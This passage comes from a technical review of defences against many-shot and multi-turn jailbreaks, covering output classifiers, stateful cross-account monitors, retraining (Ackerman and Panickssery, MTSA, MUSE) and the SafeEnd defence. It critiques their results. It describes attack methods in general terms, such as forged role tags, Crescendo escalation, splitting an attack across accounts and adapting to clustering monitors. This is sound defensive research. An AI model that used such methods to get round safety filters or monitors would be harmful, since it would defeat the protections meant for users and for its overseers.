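The final design clearly uses much less compute, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, though their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

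The gain in security is also uncertain, because testers found so few serious weaknesses. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design, 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier and 1 in 198,000 against the final version. At the older rate, they would have found about four in each of the last two tests, so chance could explain much of the difference. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, with substantial effort.

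Training the probe meant dealing directly with the problem of harmless openings. Imagine two exchanges that begin identically, one of which later turns harmful. The label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at token t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

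where z_t is the probe's smoothed score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens and τ is a setting, here 1. A token with a score of −5 then counts about 3,000 times less than one with a score of 3. The probe can label the opening harmless at almost no penalty and respond when the harmful part arrives. In this system, passing the early messages is a deliberate choice.

### What checking the answer misses

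Both Anthropic systems cover only a few kinds of weapon, so they are not designed to stop phishing emails or hate speech, which were among the goals in the Crescendo tests. In fields where the same facts serve honest and harmful purposes, even the full answer may not show which purpose the user has. The final version's probe also depends on the model's internal activations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a probe trained on single requests could misread answers in escalating conversations.

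An output filter can act only after the model has started to answer, so it also has to stop the text quickly. During the 2025 tests, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The delay can be more serious with AI agents because, as Sheta and colleagues note, a single response can delete a file or run a program before any filter has checked it.

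Finally, an attacker may split the work across several conversations, as the testers of Claude Fable 5.1 could, so that no single answer is harmful.

### Tracking queries over time

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for attacks spread across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score, turns the request into a vector and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic gets through with almost no extra delay.

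The test of the new monitor used cyberattacks spread over many accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic. With 10 times as many honest conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of the honest conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of wrong refusals. With 100 times as many honest conversations, the new monitor caught 66% while wrongly refusing 1.5%, compared with 55% caught by the ordinary one. Attacks were far more common in both tests than in the invented case, where they made up 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the new monitor's advantage may shrink further in real traffic.

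The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text from the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. Grouping related sessions therefore gives a provider evidence that reading more of one conversation does not. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers who adapt to such defences can still evade them.

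## Retraining a model to ignore harmful examples

Filters leave the model itself as easy to sway as before, whereas retraining tries to make it more resistant. In 2024, Anil and colleagues had limited success when they trained Claude 2.0 on many-shot attacks. Harmful answers started out less likely, but adding demonstrations still raised their likelihood about as fast as before. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery used a different mix of training examples, and added demonstrations then raised the likelihood much more slowly.

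They used Llama 3.1 8B in its instruction-tuned version, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

### The training examples

The training set had about 4,000 examples of three kinds:

- Many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, in which the assistant answers harmful questions or insults the user. The final answer is always a proper one, either a refusal or a polite reply.
- Ordinary conversations of varying length, about science and everyday subjects.
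- Number sequences to continue, with worked examples in the user's message, so that the model would keep its ability to learn from harmless patterns.

Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags. The other half put the whole forged conversation inside one user message and used invented tags instead.

On the attack examples, the model was trained to predict only the final answer, not the forged replies. In a side experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained it to predict some of the forged replies, hoping it would learn to tell them apart from its own. This flattened the curve very effectively, and the model did well on the other tests, but they abandoned the idea because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour itself.

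The experimenters combined retraining with tag removal, in which the provider's software deletes any real role tags from the user's text before the model reads it. An attacker then has to invent tags. To simulate this, they ran attacks with invented tags that differed between prompts but stayed the same within each one.

### Results at 48 demonstrations

The test used 100 attacks from each of four question sets. The insults and the first harmful set came from the same sources as the training data, but with new questions. The other two harmful sets came from sources that the model had not seen in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table averages their verdicts at 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third harmful set:

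| Question set | Original model | Original, tags removed | Retrained model | Retrained, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Retraining made the largest difference on insults. The original model answered 98% of the harmless questions appropriately with no demonstrations, 58% with 4 and almost none with 48. The retrained model stayed polite at every prompt length the judges checked. It also did well on questions from the two unfamiliar sources, so it had not just memorized answers to its training questions.

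Ackerman and Panickssery also measured the slope of the power law, which is how much the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token changes with each doubling of the number of demonstrations. A slope of zero means added demonstrations have no effect. On insults, retraining changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001. On the two unfamiliar harmful sets, the slope became slightly positive, so further demonstrations made harmful answers a little less likely. On the first harmful set, the slope was still negative, at −0.011.

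### What tag removal does alone

With the real tags removed, the original model already refused nearly all the harmful questions. It still insulted users in most of its answers. The share of answers rated appropriate was 27% with Claude as the judge and 46% with GPT-4 Turbo. Removing the tags also did not change the slope on insults.

Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some of this protection came from the model's limited ability. A model with 8 billion parameters may not infer what an unfamiliar tag stands for, and then it can't follow the forged conversation. In tests by Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0 inferred this within a few exchanges, and changing the tags did not weaken the attack. Removing tags may therefore protect a large model much less.

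Combining the two defences helps because an attacker can respond to tag removal by inventing tags, and retraining prepares the model for those. Retraining also works on open-weight models, where whoever runs the model can skip tag removal. On three of the four sets, harmful answers were less likely with both defences than with retraining alone. The difference is barely visible in the judged answers because close to 100% were already judged harmless with retraining alone.

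Removing tags also doesn't protect against a conversation history forged through an API, because the provider's own software adds the real tags to it. In that case, the model or a filter has to stop the attack.

### Why the slope changed this time

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the retrained model's ability to generalise to the invented tags in their training data. They write that without such examples, the model did not generalise beyond its training set, but they give no figures for that comparison. Their explanation is plausible, because a model trained on attacks in only one format could learn to resist that format rather than the pattern of the attacks.

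The two studies also differ in whether they tested on longer attacks than they trained on. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 demonstrations and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations, or 65 insults, and tested with up to 48. The flat curves in the second study therefore cover only lengths seen in training and don't show what happens with longer attacks, which was the worry in 2024.

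Model size may also matter, because larger models in the Claude 2.0 family often learned faster from demonstrations. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because even if the 4,000 examples had each filled the 8,192 tokens available, they would total about 33 million tokens, compared with about a billion in Anthropic's supervised training. To find the cause, an experimenter could train two copies of one model, one with invented tags and one without, and test both on prompts several times longer than those in training.

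Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of 128,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery could therefore have tested much longer prompts.

The 2025 paper projects, rather than tests, when longer prompts would jailbreak the retrained model on the first harmful set. It estimates that jailbreaks begin when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1, where its logarithm is zero. At 48 demonstrations, this logarithm was 0.03 for the retrained model. If it fell by 0.011 with each doubling of the demonstrations, it would reach zero after two to three doublings, which the paper puts at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's longest attacks in 2024 were more than twice that length.

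This projection depends heavily on the assumed threshold. With tags removed, the original model had a logarithm of −0.06, already past that threshold, and still gave appropriate answers 99% of the time. If −0.06 were the real threshold, the same slope would put the first jailbreaks at roughly 14,000 demonstrations. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in the threshold greatly changes the projected number of demonstrations, so only a test at full length can show where the protection ends.

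### What retraining cost

After retraining, the model refused significantly fewer of 200 requests from a test called OR-Bench that sound dangerous but are harmless. It still refused harmful requests.

To check whether the retrained model could still learn from examples in its prompt, the experimenters showed it strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by the words "evens" and "odds" in the matching order, without instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the retrained model did as well as the original. The test is narrow because the training set also included number puzzles. It doesn't show whether the model can still pick up a tone of voice or an unusual document format from examples.

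The average MT-Bench score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the data don't rule out a real fall of about half a point.

Retraining had a clearer drawback in long ordinary conversations. When the judges saw both models' answers side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the retrained model's in 18% to 23%. The retrained model explained less and used fewer lists. When answers were judged one at a time, its answers were about as likely as the original's to count as appropriate, so the change seems to be mostly one of style. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that adding more ordinary conversations, with more variety, to the training data would correct it.

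For refusals, however, the judges often preferred the retrained model. After a long run of refused requests from the second harmful source, they preferred its refusal in 67% to 70% of cases. The original model tended to give a short stock reply, while the retrained model explained why it was refusing and often suggested something else it could help with.

### Failed attempts to mark who is speaking

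Ackerman and Panickssery first hoped to avoid the confusion over tags with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. A vector could mark each token as the user's or the model's own, and an attacker can't type one into a prompt.

They tried three vectors. One came from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. Another captured the difference between user and assistant tags, and the third captured the difference between the texts inside those tags. They added these vectors at many layers and strengths, but each time the vector was either too weak to affect the attack or disrupted ordinary in-context learning along with the attack.

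The model might have treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so the experimenters next added them during retraining. They also tried random vectors and learned vectors. None reliably did better than retraining alone.

Finally, they gave the model preliminary exercises that it could solve only by using the vectors, such as repeating just the tokens marked as the assistant's. It learned these perfectly, but the skill carried over poorly to other exercises and not at all to refusing many-shot attacks. Being able to identify who wrote the text does not seem to be enough unless the model also learns to use that information in determining whether to refuse.

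### Meta's training of Llama 3

Meta had reported success with a similar method in 2024, even against 256-shot attacks. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the training had little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

For its many-shot test, Meta built a chat history of unsafe questions and answers and ended it with an unrelated prompt. Meta published results for its largest model, which has 405 billion weights. The model was safer than both competing systems it was compared with, but it refused more harmless requests than one of them. Outsiders can't check this because the tests are internal and Meta does not name the competitors. Meta also had no harmless version of the many-shot test, so its statement about false refusals is based on other kinds of prompt. The report doesn't include the number of training examples, their length or a curve, so nobody outside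 Meta can tell whether the training changed the curve's slope or only its starting point.

The model that Ackerman and Panickssery retrained belongs to the same family. Before retraining, it gave inappropriate answers to 29% to 45% of the harmful questions in two of their sets when the prompt contained 48 demonstrations. This may not contradict Meta's claim, because the final questions came from the same set as the demonstrations, which often makes the attack stronger, and the model was the smallest in Meta's report. Meta found that the 8-billion-weight model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-weight one to become comparably safe.

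Meta's earlier work could also have made the 2025 retraining easier. If the model had already partly learned to ignore harmful examples, 4,000 more training examples might have been enough to teach it the rest. A model without that preparation might respond more like Claude 2.0.

### Training on whole conversations

Training on forged demonstrations does not necessarily protect a model against escalation. Meta's testers reported that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful output. Two methods from 2025 train on such conversations and try to correct the model before it gives a harmful answer.

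In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) alternated between training an attacking model and a target model. They first fine-tuned the attacker on 100 varied example conversations. In each of three training rounds, the attacker then held conversations of up to five exchanges with the target, based on 600 harmful goals, and both models learned from the results. The target also trained on 1,000 harmless prompts per round.

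The target learns from the eventual outcome of each reply. At some point in a conversation, the program takes two alternative replies, r and r′, and continues the conversation from each until it ends. A reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness, which gives R and R′. Training then minimises

((1/η) × [ln(p_new(r)/p_old(r)) − ln(p_new(r′)/p_old(r′))] − [R − R′])²

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the update, and η controls the size of the change. Suppose that r looks harmless but leads to a bad ending with a score of 0.2, while r′ leads to a good one with 0.9. With η = 1, the error is zero when r has become about half as likely relative to r′. The model thus learns to avoid a reply because of what tends to follow it.

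The final attacker succeeded on 74.5% of 200 AdvBench requests against the original Zephyr 7B and on 23.5% after training. Against Llama 2 7B, its success rate fell from 50.5% to 24%. Two multi-turn attacks not used in the training also succeeded less often against Zephyr, with rates falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Scores for general ability barely changed.

The effect on over-refusal is unclear. Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase in the text, but a table in the same paper shows Zephyr's rate falling from 0.283 to 0.231 on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe. Their attacker also became less effective in conversations of more than five exchanges because it had learned to plan short ones, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who use longer conversations.

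*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to find the turns in a conversation that are likely to lead to a harmful answer. The search tries many possible continuations, returning more often to branches that have worked but also exploring neglected ones. A turn's risk is the share of simulated conversations passing through it that end in a harmful answer, so 12 out of 20 gives a risk of 0.6. Turns with a risk above a set threshold go into the training data, even if the model's reply there was harmless.

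For each risky turn and each successful attack, the model rewrites its own reply more safely. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Here the rewrite is the preferred answer. Yan and colleagues collected the data from conversations with Llama 3 8B and also used it to train two other models. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, compared with standard DPO:

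| Model | Attack | Original | Standard DPO | MUSE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | MUSE's own attack | 36% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | ActorAttack | 13% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | MUSE's own attack | 44.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ActorAttack | 57% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MUSE's own attack | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

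Most of the improvement on the Llama models came from standard DPO. Training on the risky earlier turns made a large further difference in only one case, ActorAttack on Qwen. MUSE's own attack still succeeded against Qwen nearly half the time, so data collected from one model may only partly protect another.

Correcting harmless replies could make a model too cautious, but Yan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Scores on mathematics and knowledge tests held up, but Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.14 to 6.71. Standard DPO accounted for less than half of that fall.

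Neither paper tested its method against many-shot prompts, and Ackerman and Panickssery did not test theirs against escalation.

### Prompts of 100,000 tokens or more

Most tests of retrained models use prompts far shorter than current models accept. Meta does not say how many tokens its 256-shot prompts contained. Lu and colleagues left many-shot jailbreaking out of their long-input benchmark because they focused on everyday tasks. Even in 2026, the prompts in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* averaged only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the model.

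Longer training examples seem to improve safety on long inputs generally. *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (2024), which is separate from the benchmark of the same name, introduced a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Training on it made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B safer on both long and short prompts, and the full set worked better overall than a short version.

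Kim and colleagues came closest to a many-shot test of a retrained model at this length when they tested the Llama 3.1 models after Meta's training. With a neutral instruction, up to 128 harmful demonstrations rarely worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, but 512, which filled 128,000 tokens, usually did. The 8-billion-parameter model resisted even at that length.

The jump on the larger model would make sense if Meta's training protected it only up to a certain length. But Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same kind of jump, and its developers are not known to have trained it against many-shot attacks, so input length may have caused both jumps. A developer who retrains a model on short attacks would still need to test it at the longest input it accepts.

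## Adding one refusal at the end of the prompt

SafeEnd, a defence from May 2026, needs neither access to the model's weights nor the hours of computing that retraining requires. The developer's software adds one harmful request and a refusal of it after the user's message, and the model then answers as usual. Kejia Chen and colleagues describe SafeEnd in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, along with a theory of why many-shot jailbreaking works.

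The paper reports far lower attack success rates with one refusal added at the end of the prompt than with any other defence tested. Other experiments also support putting safety text last, but the theory does not explain why that works, and some of the paper's figures conflict with one another.

### How the request's representation moves

Chen and colleagues first recorded how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B represented a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. They reduced the activations at the last token of each prompt to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They computed these directions only from harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations, so the plot roughly separates the two kinds.

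After one demonstration, the model's representation of the request was among those of harmful requests. It moved steadily towards those of harmless requests as demonstrations were added, and after 16 it was entirely on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues think the attack succeeds because of this drift, since a model that no longer represents a request as harmful has nothing to trigger a refusal.

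Like Bullwinkel and colleagues' study of Crescendo, this experiment had no control with harmless text of the same length and format, so the harmful content may not have caused all of the drift. Crossing to the harmless side also doesn't guarantee compliance. Qwen gave harmful answers to only 22% of requests even with 32 demonstrations, twice as many as in the last step of the plot.

### Reading demonstrations as a form of training

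The theory is that reading harmful demonstrations changes a model in nearly the same way as brief training on them. One part comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. In these models, an attention layer collects information from earlier tokens and passes a vector to another layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. If the vector is a without the demonstrations and a + δ with them, the second layer computes W(a + δ). It would compute the same thing without the demonstrations if its weights were W + ΔW, where

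ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW multiplied by a gives Wδ. Suppose all three are single numbers, with W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 0.5. With the demonstrations, the layer computes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. ΔW is 0.75, and 3.75 × 2 is also 7.5.

This equality is exact, but it holds for any text, and even for a model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as gradient descent, the standard training method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce an error, but they point out that any series of changes can be written this way. They proved an exact match with a real training step only for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, on a simple regression problem. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory but left models trained on language to later work.

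The other part of the theory is a formula for how far the request's representation moves:

1. Let Z(x; θ) be the representation of request x in a model with weights θ. Let L_i be the model's error on demonstration i, which is low when the model considers the harmful answer likely.
2. One training step on N demonstrations changes the weights by −(η/N) Σ ∇L_i. Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L_i measures how the error responds to each weight.
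3. If the step is small, the representation changes by roughly the change in each weight times the representation's sensitivity to that weight, ∇Z. This gives

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x; θ) ∇L_i

In an invented model with one weight, Z rises by 2 for each unit of weight. Two demonstrations have error gradients of −3 and −5, which average −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so Z rises by 0.8.

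The approximation in step 3 leaves out terms that depend on η², which are negligible for a small enough step. A much larger assumption, which the derivation doesn't prove, is that reading the demonstrations has the same effect as the training step. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses the same formula without this assumption. It calculates how a training step on a few examples would change the activations, then makes that change directly.

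Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested on LLaMA-7B whether learning from examples in the prompt is equivalent to gradient descent. They took one to eight examples of a text-classification task and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. The two methods made the model favor different words, and the order of the examples mattered much more in the prompt than in fine-tuning. On a set of news articles, accuracy was 42% after fine-tuning on 8 examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512, which is about what a few examples in the prompt achieved. They concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

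Chen and colleagues cite that paper in support of their theory, but its results count against the theory. They did not run the most direct test, which would be to fine-tune a model on the same harmful demonstrations and check whether its representations move in the same direction as they do during the attack.

The formula also conflicts with how the attack behaves. Because it averages the demonstrations by dividing by N, 256 similar ones should move the request no further than one. Without the division, each demonstration would add an equal push, which doesn't match the diminishing effect that Anil et al. and Bigelow et al. measured. In both versions, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, but it mattered a great deal in Dai and Patel's tests.

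### The defence and its results

A refusal placed after harmful demonstrations might counteract them. SafeEnd always adds the same pair, a question about getting past a system's security checks and a two-sentence refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) selected this pair from 256 candidates in *Safety at One Shot* to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. They trained the damaged models on it ten times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 98.8% to 10.0%, close to the 12.1% before the harmful fine-tuning. SafeEnd only adds the pair to the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.

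Chen and colleagues tested the defence against ordinary many-shot prompts, the strengthened many-shot attack from *PANDAS*, Crescendo and X-Teaming. They used requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. These are the average attack success rates over the eight combinations of attack and request set:

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
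| None | 76.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 68.3% | 40.3% | – | – |
| In-Context Defense | 66.5% | 38.6% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| Goal Prioritization | 63.6% | 36.0% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| MTSA | 33.3% | 18.8% | – | – |
| MUSE | 30.3% | 17.0% | – | – |
| SafeEnd | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The gaps mark defences that need access to the model's weights or probabilities. The paper's text gives SafeEnd's average on Llama as 2.8%, but the eight rates in its table average 2.3%.

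MTSA and MUSE, which retrain the model on multi-turn attacks, cut the rates by more than half. In-Context Defense, here with ten example refusals, lowered them only slightly. Anil and colleagues had found the same with 20 refusals and a longer attack. The perplexity filter had even less effect. Goal Prioritization here had the model write five answers and rank them. Russinovich and colleagues tested a different method under the same name.

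The results for the weaker defences are strangely uniform. On Llama, In-Context Defense prevented between 12.5% and 14.3% of otherwise successful attacks in each of the eight combinations, and the perplexity filter prevented between 10.4% and 11.8%. Defences usually stop some attacks much better than others, so this uniformity is a reason to test the results independently.

### Where the refusal goes

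On Llama 3.1 8B, the position of the refusal made a very large difference:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Among the demonstrations | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

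This could explain why In-Context Defense did so badly with ten times as many refusals, since it puts them at the start of the prompt. It also fits Dai and Patel's finding that the examples nearest the question have the most influence. Anthropic's warnings, which worked far better than example refusals, also included a sentence after the final question.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested safety instructions in the system prompt, at the start of the context. They worked well against single-turn jailbreaks in short prompts, but as the context grew, the model became less safe with the instructions than without them. Interventions on the model's activations at every token kept working at all the lengths tested.

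### What SafeEnd costs

For a 64-shot prompt on Llama, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds of delay, compared with 0.3 seconds for In-Context Defense, 0.9 for the perplexity filter and 7.5 for Goal Prioritization. MTSA and MUSE added no delay but took 5.5 and 4.2 hours of training.

Chen and colleagues also ran seven tests of general and long-input ability on each of the four models. With SafeEnd, all 28 scores fell, but none by more than 0.7 points. Llama's average fell from 33.9 to 33.6, compared with 31.3 after MTSA and 32.1 after MUSE.

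The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests from two tests of over-refusal:

| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

MUSE made both models refuse noticeably more, a drawback that its developers had not measured. SafeEnd had almost no effect, except that Qwen's refusal rate on OKTest doubled from a very low level. These tests consist of single requests, so they don't show how SafeEnd affects a long, legitimate conversation about a sensitive subject.

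The researchers also did not measure over-refusal in a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In such models, safety text close to the answer can make the model less useful. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) found that a safety reminder always present in the thinking raised over-refusal by 27.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 14 points.

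In the SafeEnd paper, the perplexity filter also lowered the score on every ability test by less than one point. But in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a perplexity filter refused a very large share of 1,000 ordinary user requests. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, and a developer would need to measure the filter's effect on their own traffic.

### Many-shot attacks on commercial models

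The rates without any defence are informative in their own right. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks that take place over a conversation worked far better than many-shot prompts:

| Attack, no defence | GPT-4o, HarmBench | GPT-4o, AdvBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| *PANDAS* | 10.5% | 10.6% | 10.8% | 10.6% |
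| Crescendo | 46.0% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 88.9% |
| X-Teaming | 89.3% | 96.2% | 36.4% | 95.7% |

The two kinds of attack performed more similarly on GPT-4 when Russinovich and colleagues compared them in 2024. Developers may since have trained their models against many-shot prompts or added filters for them. Longer prompts did not help much on two other models that Chen and colleagues tested. Prompts with 256 demonstrations succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Longer or more varied prompts might do better, since 256 demonstrations fill only a small part of a million-token context window and these all used the same style of question and answer.

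The exact rates for the conversational attacks are uncertain. For Crescendo on GPT-4o with HarmBench requests, *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) reports 44%, close to the 46% here, while Zhang and colleagues found 65% to 79%, depending on the judge and the number of attempts. For X-Teaming on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 2026 paper reports 79%, more than twice the 36.4% in the table. Even the lowest of these rates is more than three times the many-shot rate, so a provider that tests a model of this kind only with many-shot prompts would badly underestimate its risk.

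### What can the added refusal change?

With SafeEnd, the model encodes the demonstrations and the user's request exactly as it would without the added pair, because these models process text from left to right and a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The pair therefore can't work as the theory describes, by pulling the representation of the harmful request back towards the harmful region. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* uses the same left-to-right property in a different defence, noting that refusal tokens added after a prompt do not affect the model's prediction at the end of that prompt.

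The attack succeeded 42.5% to 80.3% of the time when the refusal came at the start or in the middle of the prompt, but less than 5% of the time when it came after the request. This is the opposite of what the theory suggests, because only a refusal that comes before the request can change how the model represents it.

The pair instead changes the point from which the model begins its answer. The prompt now ends with a refusal rather than a harmful request that follows many compliant answers, and the model can use that refusal when generating every token. The theory might still hold if it described the model's state at this point, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the activations there.

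The theory also has trouble explaining how one refusal can outweigh hundreds of harmful answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has a much larger gradient because safety training has linked many harmful requests to a few standard refusals. *Safety at One Shot* offers some support. It found that the main directions of the safety gradient were nearly opposite to those of harmful training. But that evidence comes from real training, and Chen and colleagues did not measure the gradients in their own attacks.

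If every harmful demonstration has an equal effect on the model, one refusal must have 256 times that effect to cancel 256 of them. An ordinary prompt contains no harmful demonstrations to offset the refusal, so adding it should make the model refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous. On XSTest, which consists of such requests, Llama's refusal rate rose by only 0.2 points. Recency, as in Dai and Patel's experiments, is a simpler explanation.

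The pair may also work by distracting the model from the user's request. The last question in the prompt is now about security checks, and it already has an answer. If the model wrote something harmless about that question, its response would count as safe even though it had not refused anything. The ability tests are evidence against this being the main explanation. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8% with the same pair added, so the model was still answering the user's question. Replacing the pair with a harmless question and answer of the same length could show how much the content of the refusal matters, but Chen and colleagues did not include this comparison.

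### Figures that do not agree

The paper labels its main results as 32-shot, but they do not match its graph of success rate against number of demonstrations. In the main table, many-shot attacks on undefended Qwen succeed 39.5% of the time on HarmBench. In the graph, Qwen's rate is 22.0% with 32 demonstrations and reaches 39.5% only with 256. Llama's 63.5% in the table matches its peak in the graph, at 64 demonstrations. The table therefore seems to contain each model's highest rate rather than its rate at 32 shots. At 32 shots, SafeEnd would lower Qwen's rate from 22.0% rather than 39.5%, which is still a large reduction but much smaller than the one in the table.

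The prompt lengths are doubtful too. Chen and colleagues list average lengths for eight models after adding SafeEnd, from 1,647 to 5,330 tokens. All eight figures are identical to the average lengths of successful attacks reported in *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which did not use SafeEnd. Six of the eight models appear nowhere else in the SafeEnd experiments. The figures probably describe X-Teaming conversations, so the length of SafeEnd's many-shot prompts is unknown.

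Rahman and colleagues also list 46.0% for Crescendo on GPT-4o, the same rate as in the SafeEnd table. The match could be a coincidence, but the figure may be an earlier result rather than a new measurement.

### Sixteen zeros

With SafeEnd, Crescendo and X-Teaming had a 0.0% success rate on all four models and both sets of requests, 16 results in total. Many-shot attacks still succeeded 3.5% to 4.9% of the time. On GPT-4o, SafeEnd cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to zero, but cut the many-shot rate, which had been 10%, only by about half. Chance can't explain this difference, because if Crescendo's true success rate were 4%, a test with 200 requests would produce no successes only about 0.03% of the time.

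Part of the explanation might be that these attacks take several steps. If the software adds the pair to every message, an attacker has to get past it at each step. A model that accepted each of five steps 30% of the time would let the whole attack through only 0.2% of the time. But Crescendo normally rewords a message and tries again after a refusal, which should produce at least a few successes. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they added the pair at every step, or whether the attacker could react to the defended model. If they replayed conversations recorded without the defence, the zeros would be weak evidence of how well it works against a live attacker.

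The judge may also have missed some harmful answers. A model that has just read a refusal might repeat it and then help anyway, and a classifier that relies on refusal phrases could label that answer safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine safety classifiers for this error by inserting refusal phrases into harmful answers. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, the judge in the SafeEnd tests, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of the answers to their attacks, while HarmBench's own classifier agreed with it on 84.5%. Chen and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for checks on the judge, but that appendix describes only how they checked the demonstrations. People could read a sample of the defended answers to see whether the models really refused.

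### An attacker who knows about the defence

All four attacks predate SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues did not test one designed to get around it, though they list more adaptive attackers as future work. Attackers could plan for the added pair because it is fixed and public. In Wei and colleagues' tests, attackers who optimised against a prompt that already contained refusals still succeeded fairly often. SafeEnd also gives no protection if someone running an open-weight model leaves the pair out.

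The code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. Developers who want to use SafeEnd should therefore test it with their own chat template, against an attacker who can respond to the model's refusals.
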